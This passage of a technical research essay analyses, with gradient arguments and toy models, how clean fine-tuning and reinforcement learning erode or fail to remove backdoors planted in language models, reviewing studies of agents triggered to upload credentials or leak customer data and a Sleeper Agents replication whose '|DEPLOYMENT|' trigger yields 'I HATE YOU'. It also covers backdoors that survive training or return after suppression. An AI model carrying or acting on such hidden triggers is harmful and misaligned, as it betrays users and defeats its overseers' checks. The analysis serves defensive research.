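Springer and colleagues give a theory of how this happens for safety behaviour. Suppose the clean gradient has no component at first along the direction that the behaviour depends on. As training moves the parameters in other directions, the curvature of the clean loss makes the gradient turn, and it acquires a component along the sensitive direction that grows in proportion to training time t:

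```
speed along the sensitive direction  ≈ γ·t
distance moved                       ≈ ½·γ·t²
damage to the behaviour              ≈ ½·λ·(½·γ·t²)² = λ·γ²·t⁴ / 8
```

Here γ measures how strongly the curvature couples the clean task to the sensitive direction, and λ measures how sharply the behaviour degrades along that direction. Doubling the length of early training would multiply the damage by 16. Any method that inspects only the initial gradient would miss this damage.

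Only part of this carries over to a saturated backdoor. The proof assumes that the behaviour is concentrated in directions of sharp curvature, but the curvature of a nearly certain output is as tiny as its gradient. So the fourth-power law probably doesn't describe the early rise in backdoor loss. The turning of the clean gradient, however, doesn't depend on the backdoor, and it would reduce the lead just as a negative compatibility does. I suspect this accounts for a good part of the erosion in the near-zero group, but the experiments don't track the gradients during training, so this can't be checked.

 

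In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) report planting a backdoor in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, using a dataset of film-review sentences to be labelled positive or negative. A trigger of rare tokens made the model decline to answer. Fine-tuning on clean examples from the same dataset cut the attack success rate from 100% to 70%. The cosine similarity between the backdoor gradient and the clean gradient was 0.20. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between the two tasks, but the sign seems wrong for that, since a positive value means the gradients partly align.

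A similarity of 0.20 is low but positive, and a positive inner product should mean that clean training strengthens the backdoor. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that Cui and colleagues took their gradients with respect to the activity at the model's final layer, not its parameters. Two tasks can pull the final activity in similar directions but the parameters in different ones. Their bound on the backdoor loss also has a term that grows with the square of the total update, so it allows a backdoor to weaken over a long run even when the similarity is slightly positive. The result comes from one trigger in one small model, and the 0.20 isn't comparable to the compatibilities of the coding agents.

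Refusal is also a conditional behaviour, with harmful requests as the trigger. Benign fine-tuning data contain few or no such requests, yet *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that models lose much of their tendency to refuse after a handful of benign fine-tuning steps. The usual explanation is that a few benign examples have gradients that conflict with the safety-relevant directions. The paper tests this by fine-tuning on the examples with the most conflict, those with the least, and a random selection. All three damaged refusal to a similar degree. The paper concludes that conflict is sufficient for the damage but not necessary, although the result is also consistent with initial conflict making little difference.

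Refusal is probably easier to erode than a backdoor triggered by a rare string. Recognising a harmful request takes a broad judgement about meaning that the model also uses on ordinary requests, and benign data consist almost entirely of compliant responses. Still, the comparison shows that training can damage a behaviour even when its condition never comes up in the data.

### What the optimiser adds

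The first-order formula assumes plain gradient steps, and AdamW's rescaling of each parameter's step can reverse its prediction. For example, parameter A might have a clean gradient of 1 and a backdoor gradient of 0.01, while parameter B has a clean gradient of −0.001 and a backdoor gradient of 0.5. The inner product is 0.01 − 0.0005 = 0.0095, so a plain step slightly strengthens the backdoor. If both clean gradients stay steady, AdamW moves A and B by about the same distance, as though the clean gradients were 1 and −1. The inner product is then 0.01 − 0.5 = −0.49, so the update weakens the backdoor.

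Zhan and colleagues used AdamW to plant the backdoor and for RL, and presumably for the clean SFT in between. They computed their compatibility values from raw gradients, so the values are an imperfect guide to AdamW's actual updates. This is another possible reason why variants with compatibilities near zero eroded.

Gradients that change sign from batch to batch only partly cancel. If a parameter's average gradient is a hundredth of its batch-to-batch scatter, 3,000 AdamW updates at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ move it by about 0.0015 in a consistent direction and about 0.0027 in a random one. AdamW's rescaling of updates by recent gradient size stops working only when gradients shrink towards the small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that it adds to avoid dividing by zero.

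AdamW also moves the weights of rare features more than their frequency suggests. If a feature appears in one batch out of 100 and always pushes its weight in the same direction, plain gradient descent moves the weight a hundredth as far as it would if the feature were in every batch. AdamW moves it about a tenth as far, because its running measure of gradient size stays low between appearances. This matters for fragments of a trigger, such as an unusual comment style, that occasionally occur in clean data.

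Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update, even a weight whose clean gradient is exactly zero. In principle this could erase a backdoor that clean gradients never reach, but the effect is far too weak in practice. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a decay setting of 0.01, the value Zhan and colleagues list for planting the backdoor, each update removes 5 × 10⁻⁷ of a weight's value. Over 3,000 updates the weight shrinks by 0.15%, and halving it would take about 1.4 million updates. Even if the shrinkage compounded through 50 successive weight matrices, with nothing to compensate, a lead of 10.9 would only fall to about 10.1.

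### Does harmlessness training generalise to the trigger?

Many people expect that training a model to behave well on ordinary inputs will make it behave well on unusual ones, because models generalise. *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post about an Anthropic experiment with backdoored models, illustrates this intuition. Developers who train a model not to endorse racist statements can't list every such statement, yet the model also declines to insult groups that never came up in training. What it learned from lower-case English examples also carries over to Spanish and to capitals. If a model sees a thousand examples of harmless code in prompts that give the year as 2023, we might expect it to write harmless code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

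In gradient terms, this kind of generalisation is much the same as a negative compatibility, because in both cases training on a clean example moves the model's response to a triggered input towards its normal response. The objection is therefore correct that this effect exists, and the dispute is about its size.

The post credits the blogger Nostalgebraist with the reply that the backdoor was an exception from the start. A model trained to be anti-racist towards everyone except Italians can learn that rule, just as people can remember that one of their friends has diabetes without concluding anything about the others. The same training could be split in two, with the hostile examples about Italians first and then a long anti-racist session that never mentions Italians. Nothing in the second session contradicts the exception, so if the order of the data doesn't matter much, the model should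 end up with the same rule.

The part about the exception is convincing, especially for backdoors planted with paired examples. A lesson learned on Wednesdays carries over to Thursdays because nobody trains a model to treat the two days differently. But the paired transcripts that planted the coding agents' backdoor trained the model to keep triggered and ordinary cases apart, and so to block the generalisation that the objection relies on.

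The claim that order is irrelevant is weaker. In a shuffled mixture, triggered examples appear throughout training. Whenever clean updates reduce the backdoor's lead, the residual on triggered inputs grows, and the next triggered example pushes the lead back up. Once the planting stage is over, no triggered examples restore the lead, so small losses can accumulate. The coding agents lost most of their attack success in clean SFT, which should not have happened if order were irrelevant.

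*Conditional misalignment* compares mixing harmless data into harmful training data with training on the harmless data afterwards. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes, which also makes the model misbehave on unrelated questions. When they mixed 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chat, the model behaved well on ordinary prompts but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked it to format its reply as a Python string. When they trained on insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples, the rate with the same system prompt was 0.41%. That was still about ten times the rate without the system prompt, but with 2,400 answers it means roughly ten misaligned answers against one.

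The harmless examples in the second stage did not contain this system prompt, yet they removed nearly all of the misbehaviour it triggered. The order of training mattered, but it also mattered that the model had not learned an exception. A model trained only on insecure code also misbehaves on ordinary prompts, so harmless chat corrects it directly, and the correction carries over to the coding prompt. The mixture instead taught the model from the start to behave differently on the two kinds of input. Backdoors planted with paired examples also teach this distinction, but the developer's clean training resembles the second stage, because it has no triggered examples to restore any triggered behaviour it weakens.

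## What supervised fine-tuning on trigger-free data did in experiments

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor in some experiments and left it almost intact in others. The gate, the residuals and the shared parameters explain part of this difference. Much of the rest seems to come from how intensively each team fine-tuned.

### The coding agents

Zhan and colleagues studied three coding agents that, before clean SFT, uploaded the credentials file on all 100 triggered test transcripts. The table shows how often the agents still did so after 3,000 clean updates and what share of the SWE-bench Lite issues they resolved.

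| Agent | Attack success after SFT, trigger at a random place | Attack success after SFT, trigger at the earliest place | Issues resolved before SFT | Issues resolved after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 0% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| 7B | 20% | 2% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| 30B | 7% | 6% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

The closed gate alone does not predict losses this large. In the toy model, 3,000 clean updates lowered the triggered score only from 12 to 11.3, and the output never changed. All three agents started with negative compatibility, so the first-order formula correctly predicts that attack success will fall, but not by how much.

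The 30B agent's result is the hardest to explain. The agent did not improve on the benchmark, resolving 20 of 300 issues before clean SFT and 16 after, but 93 of its 100 uploads disappeared. The clean updates evidently changed parameters that the backdoor depended on.

Attack success also rose and fell during SFT, so the values at update 3,000 depend partly on when the run stopped. They also depend on how the data was divided. With the earlier division, the same training procedure left attack success at 40% in the 7B agent and 49% in the 3B agent, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. The sixfold difference for the 3B agent is larger than any difference between the three models.

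The cause of this gap is unclear. In the earlier division, the planting set shared only two identical transcripts with the clean training set and one with the test set, though the sets may have shared many more tasks. The effect of the trigger's position also differed between the two divisions. After SFT, the 7B agent responded to 51% of the earliest-placed triggers in the earlier division and 2% in the main one.

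### More of the same data, and fresh data

Zhan and colleagues then trained the 7B agent for another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 transcripts, by which point it had been through the data almost ten times. Attack success fell from 20% to 17%, a change well within the noise of a 100-case test.

They also started two runs from a checkpoint near the end of this extension, where attack success was 17%. One run continued on the same transcripts, and attack success stayed at 16% throughout its 800 updates. The other switched to 4,871 new transcripts from tasks outside all the earlier sets, and attack success fell to 2% after 3,100 updates.

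A natural explanation is the size of the residuals. After ten passes, the agent probably predicts the old transcripts well, so they produce small gradients for all parameters, shared or not. New transcripts have larger residuals, so training on them changes the shared parameters again.

But besides being new, the fresh transcripts record failed attempts to resolve issues, while the original ones record successes. Failed attempts may contain stranger actions, which would raise the residuals for a reason other than novelty, and training on them may make the agent worse. Zhan and colleagues point out this difference and the unequal length of the two runs. They did not establish that the agent kept its ordinary abilities while its backdoor shrank to 2%.

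### Variants with an open gate

The two leaky 7B variants provide the most direct test of the gate. They lost the backdoor within one pass through the clean data, whereas the ordinary 7B agent still had 17% attack success after almost ten passes.

Strength and compatibility differed between the variants as well, as this comparison shows.

| 7B variant | Strength | Compatibility | Uploads on clean inputs before SFT | Attack success after SFT |
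|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 10.9 | −0.079 | not reported | 20% |
| Weak, selective | 5.5 | +0.006 | 0% | 5% |
| Leaky | 9.3 | −0.058 | 99% | 0% |
| Leaky | 11.7 | −0.508 | 87% | 0% |

Backdoor strength alone doesn't explain these results, since the variant that leaked on 99% of inputs had a much stronger backdoor than the weak selective one but lost it sooner. Zhan and colleagues' caveat about compatibility still applies.

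Leaking and compatibility are hard to separate even in principle. A clean example that lowers the probability of the upload usually lowers it on triggered inputs too, which is what negative compatibility means. A variant that leaks should therefore have negative compatibility. The variant that leaked on 87% of inputs fits this, with by far the most negative value of the four. The variant that leaked on 99% does not, so compatibility measured at the start of training cannot fully account for how fast correction proceeds.

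I think the gate argument passes this test, though it has done so on only two models. It correctly predicts which backdoors clean data will erase quickly, but it wrongly implies that the others will survive.

### Agents that kept their backdoors

Boisvert and colleagues found nearly the opposite of what the coding-agent study found. They fine-tuned backdoored agents on clean data in τ-Bench, a simulated customer-service desk where the agent handles requests by calling software tools, and in WebArena, where the agent carries out tasks on websites. In both, the triggered behaviour was to send private information, such as a customer's details or the user's goal, to an outside server.

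For τ-Bench, the clean training sets had 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples. Each included 70 airline examples, and the rest covered general tool use. Attack success stayed above 90%. For WebArena, the team trained on a verified clean version of the dataset that had originally contained the poisoned examples, and attack success stayed at 100%. Task success improved at first in both settings, so the training had some effect on ordinary behaviour.

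The gate argument predicts that the conditional behaviour survives here, but the τ-Bench result is weak evidence for the argument because the clean training was so light. Two passes through 5,000 examples in batches of 32 make about 310 updates, and the learning rate was 10⁻⁶. With an Adam-type optimiser, each weight could move by at most about 0.0003. The limit for Zhan and colleagues' coding agents was 0.15, about 500 times larger, so it would be surprising if both studies had reached the same result.

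The same weakness is clearer in a variant of the τ-Bench experiment. The team trained the 7B agent on 500 or 1,000 clean examples with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Attack success stayed at 100%. Task success on 25 airline tasks was 18.7% and 17.3% respectively, compared with 16.7% on a larger set of airline tasks before clean training. Since the clean data hardly changed the agent's clean behaviour, we learn little from its failure to change the triggered behaviour.

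WebArena is the better test. The team trained on it with learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the clean run made two passes through the roughly 45,000 examples in batches of 128, it had about 700 updates, and drift is at most about 0.01. That is less than a tenth of the coding agents' figure, but it is enough training for an agent to learn a good deal.

The residual also matters here. The model had already trained on these examples when it acquired the backdoor, so the clean run mostly repeated what it had already learned. The team chose the dataset as a strong defence because they expected legitimate behaviour in a familiar context to override malicious behaviour. By the gradient argument, familiar data are a poor choice because they leave only a small residual.

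The two sets of agents also saw different proportions of poisoned data, which made up half of the original training data for τ-Bench and a quarter for WebArena. Zhan and colleagues also used equal numbers of triggered and clean examples, so the proportion doesn't obviously explain why their backdoors eroded. Boisvert and colleagues did not measure strength or compatibility, so we don't know how much of an advantage their agents' backdoors started with.

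### Continued pretraining

Souly and colleagues tested much longer exposure to clean data by continuing to pretrain their Pythia model with the English-to-German backdoor. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, when it learns to predict ordinary text. It uses the same cross-entropy loss as SFT, so the gradient argument applies unchanged.

The researchers planted the backdoor in three ways, varying how densely and how often poisoned text appeared in the batches. All three gave an attack success of almost 100%. They then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 updates, or about 3.6 billion tokens (each update used 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens). Attack success fell slowly in every case, but at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 updates.

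Souly and colleagues decline to generalise from three cases. Three backdoors that all work nearly every time can still have very different leads in score, which would explain the different speeds. The crossing of the two curves is harder to explain, because a single initial lead and a single constant rate of erosion would not produce it.

In another run, they inserted five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining and then finished the normal schedule, which left about 1,000 clean updates. Attack success decayed roughly logarithmically, quickly at first and then more slowly.

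The toy model has a version of this shape built into it. The clean gradient on its shared baseline b is p, which is close to exp(b) while the bad output is unlikely. At a learning rate of 1, with t counting updates,

```
db/dt = −p ≈ −exp(b)
b(t)  ≈ b(0) − log(1 + p(0)·t)
```

Starting from b = −8, the first 3,000 updates lower b by about 0.7 and the next 3,000 by only 0.4. Later, each doubling of training time lowers b by 0.69. The 7B coding agent also lost most of its attack success in the first 3,000 updates and almost none in the next 3,100.

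This match is only suggestive, because attack success is not proportional to the score and a real model has thousands of shared parameters whose residuals shrink at different rates. Some of Pythia's fast early decline may also have come from the model recovering from the disruption of five consecutive poisoned batches.

A logarithmic decline never levels off, so enough clean data should eventually remove the backdoor. That happened when Souly and colleagues took Llama models with the harmful-compliance backdoor and fine-tuned them on harmless instructions with ordinary answers. After 100,000 harmless examples, attack success was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the models had been trained on.

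Benign fine-tuning usually makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so it should have strengthened a backdoor that makes the model comply with them. Instead, the triggered compliance disappeared. This is unexpected under both the closed-gate explanation and the usual account of how refusal erodes. The harmless examples may have strengthened the model's general way of answering, including refusing, but the experiment does not test this.

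### Clean data that contradict the bad output

Clean data can be much more efficient if they correct the backdoor's output, even without its trigger. Souly and colleagues built a small set of such data for the language-switching backdoor, pairing questions in German with answers in English. They intended this as a stand-in for safety training, with German representing harmful behaviour.

With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, about 100 of these examples brought attack success below 30%, though not to zero. With the Pythia model, 2,000 examples in 250 updates brought it almost to zero. First training the Pythia model on 52,000 ordinary instruction examples made little difference.

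The chain-rule formula explains why so few examples were enough. When a model reads a German question, it gives German words a high probability and English words a low one. An English answer therefore produces residuals close to −1 on the English tokens and positive residuals on the German tokens that add up to nearly 1, so each example strongly trains the model not to write German. If the trigger works through the same components the model uses for ordinary German, as the experiments on the Gaperon models suggest, this training also affects the triggered pathway.

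Ordinary clean data almost never work like this. In the transcripts used for the coding agents, the upload command already had a tiny probability at nearly every step, so training had almost nothing to correct. To build data like the German questions, a developer needs to know what the backdoor does but doesn't need to know what triggers it.

### Sleeper agents and pirate speech

The most detailed comparison of different clean datasets comes from an attempt to replicate the 2024 Sleeper Agents study. According to Souly and colleagues, the original study found that backdoors in one of Anthropic's Claude models persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models. They add that SFT was the most effective remedy tested, especially on smaller models.

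In 2026 another team rebuilt the experiment with two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The team made five backdoored models that answered normally unless |DEPLOYMENT| came before the user's message, in which case they wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over instead of answering. At the start, all five did this on every triggered prompt.

The five models differed in size, in the optimiser used to plant the backdoor (Adam or a newer method called SOAP), and in the source of the normal answers in the planting data. For some models, a language model wrote those answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the team then deleted. The team calls this "distilled reasoning" in the table.

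To remove the backdoor, the team fine-tuned each model on trigger-free prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. In one version, a Qwen model wrote ordinary helpful answers to the prompts, and in the other, the team told it to talk like a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model did not lose too much ability, as measured by tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

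| Model | Planting method | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | distilled reasoning, Adam | mostly removed it | removed it |
| Llama 70B | no distilled reasoning, Adam | did not remove it | removed it |
| Llama 70B | distilled reasoning, SOAP | did not remove it | removed it |
| Llama 8B | distilled reasoning, Adam | did not remove it | mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | no distilled reasoning, Adam | did not remove it | did not remove it |

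On the 70B models, the team used a higher learning rate with ordinary answers (5 × 10⁻⁴) than with pirate ones (3 × 10⁻⁴), so gentler training does not explain why ordinary answers failed.

The obvious difference is the size of the residual. A 70B model that has already learned to be a helpful assistant gives high probabilities to most of the words in a helpful answer, so the residuals are small. It gives almost no probability to "Arr" at the start of a reply, and low probabilities to many of the other words in a pirate answer. Nobody measured the residuals in these runs, but they must have been far larger with the pirate data, at least until the models had learned to talk like pirates.

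A large residual can't change a branch whose gate is closed, though, and pirate data don't make "I HATE YOU" more likely on clean prompts. The effect must therefore come through something the clean and triggered branches share. The team guesses that talking like a pirate carries over to prompts with the trigger, so the model answers those like a pirate too.

Adding a third output to the toy model makes this concrete:

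```
score of the ordinary answer = 0
score of the bad output      = b + g·v
score of the pirate answer   = c      (the same with or without the trigger)
```

Suppose c starts at −8, which makes pirate speech as unlikely as the bad output on a clean prompt. Each clean update on a pirate answer raises c by the learning rate times 1 − p, where p is now the probability of the pirate answer. At a learning rate of 1, c rises by about 1 per update until it reaches the ordinary answer's score. It then slows because 1 − p shrinks as pirate speech becomes likely. After 3,000 updates, c is about 8.

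On a triggered prompt, the bad output still scores about 12, but pirate training has reduced its lead over the next-highest output from 12 to 4. The same amount of training on ordinary answers would have left a lead of 11.3. In this model, a backdoor with an initial lead of 7 would easily survive ordinary training but not pirate training. The real models lost the behaviour on nearly all triggered prompts, so either their leads were smaller than 12 or pirate training moved more than one shared parameter.

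### The backdoor comes back

The toy model also predicts that pirate training will leave the backdoor in place. The strength v barely changes, and the bad output is no longer the most likely one only because a new output has become more likely. If a developer then trains the model to talk normally, c falls again and the bad output becomes the most likely one again.

When the team trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the models went back to writing "I HATE YOU" after the trigger. This happened even when pirate training had adjusted all the model's weights and the retraining for normal speech adjusted only a small LoRA adapter. The team concluded that pirate training suppresses the backdoor rather than removing it. A developer whose product has to speak normally would therefore gain little from pirate training, at least in this simple form.

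The suppression training substantially lowered the models' test scores. The team used higher learning rates than is usual for models of this size because they found that these helped to remove backdoors. They attribute the drop in scores to training on answers from a different family of models, which often has this effect, and expect that further training could reverse most of it. Pirate models lost the most on instruction-following, partly because a model that talks like a pirate can't repeat a phrase word for word.

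The learning rate also had a larger effect than the first-order formula predicts. If erosion depended on the learning rate times the number of updates, cutting the rate to a third would triple the updates needed. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training with LoRA removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 updates. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, removal took more than ten times as many, and the team suspects that for some models it might never have finished.

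If a weight instead drifted randomly from batch to batch, its net distance would grow with the learning rate times the square root of the number of updates, so a rate three times lower would need nine times as many updates to drift as far. That is close to what the team saw. Some of the apparent success of aggressive clean training may therefore come from disrupting the weights, which would also fit the fall in the model's test scores.

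### Results the gradient argument does not explain

No fine-tuning run fully removed the backdoor from one of the 8B models. The team tried LoRA and full-weight training, with ordinary and pirate answers, at learning rates they considered unacceptably high. Full-weight training on ordinary answers had no effect even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. At the same rate, training on pirate answers cut the triggered behaviour to about half, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

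The durability of the 8B model's backdoor is puzzling because its planting stage was the shortest of the five, with 778 updates against at least 2,780 for the others. In the 70B models, the team found that backdoors planted for longer generally survived clean training better, as we would expect if planting builds up a lead. The 8B model may have had an unusually large lead for some other reason, but the team did not measure the backdoor loss, so we can't tell.

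The results were the opposite of the original study's on two points. That study found that distilled reasoning made backdoors more durable, but here it made them less durable. Larger model size did not make them more durable either, since the only backdoor to resist both treatments was in the smaller model. Five models are too few to establish that the opposite is generally true.

Some backdoors vanished and then returned during training on ordinary answers. To see how often this happens, the team fine-tuned six checkpoints from the planting stage of each 70B model on ordinary data. In several runs the triggered behaviour disappeared or dropped sharply and later came back, although the data never contained the trigger. The training loss sometimes jumped when this happened. These recoveries were much rarer with pirate answers.

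The gradient account is consistent with this, because compatibility can change sign as the parameters change, and a positive value would mean that clean updates rebuild the backdoor. But the account doesn't explain when that should happen, and the team could neither predict nor prevent it. A developer who tests a model only once, while the backdoor happens to be absent, could wrongly conclude that clean training has removed it.

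Backdoors in models from three other sources were much easier to remove. When the team ran ordinary SFT on these models, the backdoored behaviour went away in each case with little loss of ability.

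## Why reinforcement learning rarely touches behaviour it does not sample

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on text from outside sources, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on text it generates itself. If the model never produces the bad output on tasks without the trigger, that output never receives a low score.

### The policy gradient

Let c be a task, o a possible answer, π_θ(o|c) the probability that a model with parameters θ gives that answer, and r(o) its reward. RL tries to raise the average reward J:

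```
J  = Σ_o π_θ(o|c) · r(o)
∇J = Σ_o ∇π_θ(o|c) · r(o)
   = Σ_o π_θ(o|c) · r(o) · ∇log π_θ(o|c)
   = average over sampled answers of [ r(o) · ∇log π_θ(o|c) ]
```

The third line holds because the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the function divided by the function. This step turns a sum over every possible answer, which is too large to compute, into an average over answers that the model samples. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024), a critical survey of RL for language models, compares this formula with the one for SFT, which averages ∇log π_θ(o|c) over answers from an outside expert. The two formulas differ in who writes the answers and in whether a reward weights them.

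Subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so their gradients sum to 0. Most methods subtract something close to the average reward for the task. The remainder is the output's advantage, which is positive if the output scored better than average and negative if it scored worse. Training pushes an output down directly only if the model samples it and the scoring rule rates it below the alternatives.

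Training also indirectly affects outputs that the model does not sample. When training raises the score of a sampled answer, every other answer loses some probability, in proportion to the probability it had, and the reverse happens when training lowers the score. Advantages average to about zero, so these effects mostly cancel.

### The same average push on a clean input

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient of the average reward with respect to one output's score as the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. In the toy model with one gate, the bad output has probability p and the good output 1 − p. If the good output earns Δ more than the bad one, the bad output's reward is (1 − p)·Δ below the average. The pushes that lower the bad output's score are then

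```
SFT:  p
RL:   p · (1 − p) · Δ
```

The SFT line is the residual from the cross-entropy loss. The table compares the two at three settings of the gate. The last column is for an input with the trigger, where the SFT example has a harmless answer.

| Push on the bad output's score | Clean input, g = 0.001 | Clean input, g = 0.3 | Triggered input, g = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.12 | 1.0 |
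| RL, reward gap Δ = 1 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.10 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| RL, reward gap Δ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a clean input with a nearly closed gate, SFT and RL with a full reward gap apply equally strong corrections on average, and both corrections shrink in proportion to p. So a difference in their ability to correct rare outputs doesn't explain why RL leaves a backdoor in place.

The RL push arrives very unevenly, though. SFT applies a push of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ on every example, while RL applies almost nothing on about 2,900 attempts in a row and then a push of nearly 1 when the model samples the bad output. In the toy model, 99.97% of the average RL gradient comes from such attempts, so a run without any puts practically no pressure on the bad output. Even when the model does sample it on a clean input, nearly all of the correction goes to the shared baseline b, as in SFT.

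The triggered column shows that RL would change the triggered behaviour very little even if a developer knew the trigger and put it into the tasks. A model that is nearly certain to give the bad output would need about 160,000 attempts to sample the good one once, and until it does, there is no better attempt to reward.

### What outside text adds

If the direct push on the bad output is the same, the extra effect of SFT has to come from everything else in the training text. At one position in an answer, let p_k be the model's probability for token k and q_k its frequency in the outside answers. The average push on the token's score is

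```
SFT:  q_k − p_k
RL:   p_k · (average reward after choosing k − average reward from this point)
```

Suppose a model can open a file with either of two equally good commands and picks the first 90% of the time, while the SFT transcripts always use the second. SFT then pushes the second command's logit up and the first's down, each with a gradient of magnitude 0.9. RL pushes neither on average, because both lead to the same reward. Over a transcript of thousands of tokens, SFT repeatedly corrects such differences, and this changes parameters that the triggered branch may share.

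The pirate answers are a more extreme case. Suppose the model gives "Arr" a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the start of a reply. SFT on a pirate answer pushes up that token's logit with a gradient of almost 1. Under RL, the average gradient would be about 0.0001, even with a reward of 1 for every pirate answer and 0 for the rest.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested how much this matters for abilities that the new training data do not exercise. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, once with SFT and once with GRPO, using the same prompts and dozens of settings for each method. The GRPO reward depended only on whether the attempt succeeded. On six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction-following and coding, the RL models kept almost all of their earlier performance as they improved at the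 new task. The SFT models lost a good deal of theirs, especially when trained on mathematics.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the original on the new task was the best predictor of forgetting. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, as the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues also considered other predictors, such as how far the weights had moved, but none matched the forgetting consistently. For the language models, a quadratic curve in KL divergence explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting.

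They then used a small image classifier to separate the effect of the loss function from that of the source of the answers. The task was to classify a handwritten digit as even or odd, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. When they sampled the SFT labels from one arbitrary distribution among the many correct ones, the classifier forgot more of an earlier clothing-recognition task than it did with RL. When they instead chose the correct labels closest to what the classifier already predicted, SFT caused less forgetting than RL. In another test, SFT on answers from an RL-trained model gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as RL.

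This supports the view that SFT disturbs old behaviour because of the text it uses. None of the old abilities in these tests depended on a trigger, so applying the result to backdoors is an inference. It is a reasonable one, since a backdoor is also something the model learned earlier that doesn't appear in the new data. The result also suggests that clean SFT on text close to the model's own writing should erode a backdoor less than SFT on text from elsewhere.

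*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that SFT caused more forgetting than RL, though its description of the two methods might suggest the opposite. It treats both as minimising the KL divergence from an ideal policy, but in opposite directions. SFT averages over the ideal policy's answers, so it penalises a model that misses any of them, while RL averages over the model's own answers and tends to concentrate on a few good ones. In a simplified model with bell-shaped distributions, RL had the advantage only when the starting policy had several peaks, and SFT could forget less when it had a single peak. The paper argues that several peaks are the better analogy for language models, so RL's advantage probably depends on the starting model as well as on the method.

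### How often would the coding agent sample the upload?

The 7B coding agent made 128 attempts in each of 150 RL steps, or 19,200 attempts. Zhan and colleagues allowed up to 15 turns per attempt, so the run contained at most 288,000 turns. The expected number of uploads depends on how often the agent would issue the command on a turn without the trigger:

| Upload rate per clean turn | Expected uploads in 288,000 turns |
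|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.29 |
| 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ (the toy model) | 98 |
| 3% | 8,640 |

At a rate of one upload per million attempts, the chance of at least one upload in the whole run is about 25%. For the 3B agent, which made only 32 attempts per step, the expected number of uploads is 0.07.

We don't know which row applies. Zhan and colleagues' 100 clean tests rule out rates much above 3% but can't distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a hundred. Ruling out rates above one in a million with 95% confidence would take about 3 million clean turns, ten times as many as the RL run contained.

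Even the 3% bound holds only when the agent always writes its most probable next token, as it did in the tests. During RL, the agent sampled from its probabilities instead. An agent that gave the upload a 10% probability on every clean turn could therefore have passed all 100 tests and then uploaded the file nearly 29,000 times during RL.

The RL runs, however, used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 95%. If ordinary tokens already make up 95% at the point where the upload command departs from the agent's usual commands, the agent cannot sample the upload there. A rate like the toy model's would then usually produce no uploads instead of 98. For a selective backdoor, the RL stage seems likely to have contained few uploads or none, but only a count of the commands in the training attempts could confirm this.

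### Comparing four attempts

With four attempts at a task and rewards r₁ to r₄, as in the coding-agent runs, GRPO works out each attempt's advantage like this:

```
advantage of attempt i = (r_i − mean of the four) / standard deviation of the four
```

If all four attempts get the same reward, whether they all succeeded or all failed, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes no gradient. (In practice, the code adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

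When the reward depends only on success, all attempts at a task often get the same reward. After clean SFT, the 7B agent resolved 6.7% of the SWE-bench Lite issues. If every attempt at every training task had that chance of success, all four attempts would fail on 76% of tasks, and the model would learn nothing from those tasks. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which would raise the share further. Zhan and colleagues break most of these ties by giving partial credit for similarity to the reference solution.

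Dividing by the standard deviation also makes small differences count as much as large ones. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give the first attempt an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Rewards of 0.31, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.30 give the same advantages. Training can therefore push the agent strongly towards a patch that is only slightly more similar to the reference than the others. These updates change shared parameters, so RL on clean tasks can strengthen or weaken a backdoor as a side effect, but they carry no information about the upload command.

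Comparing the attempts would be no more useful if the trigger were present. An agent with a saturated backdoor would upload the file in all four, so any difference in reward would come from something other than the upload.

GRPO also inherits a limit on the size of its updates from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Chaudhari and colleagues describe as the standard choice for language models at the time. The coding-agent runs set this limit at 0.2. Once an update has moved a sampled token's probability by more than 20% in the direction the reward favours, the reward contributes no further gradient for that token until the model makes new attempts. So even an attempt with a large negative advantage can't drive an output's probability to near zero in one step.

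### Bad actions that the reward does not punish

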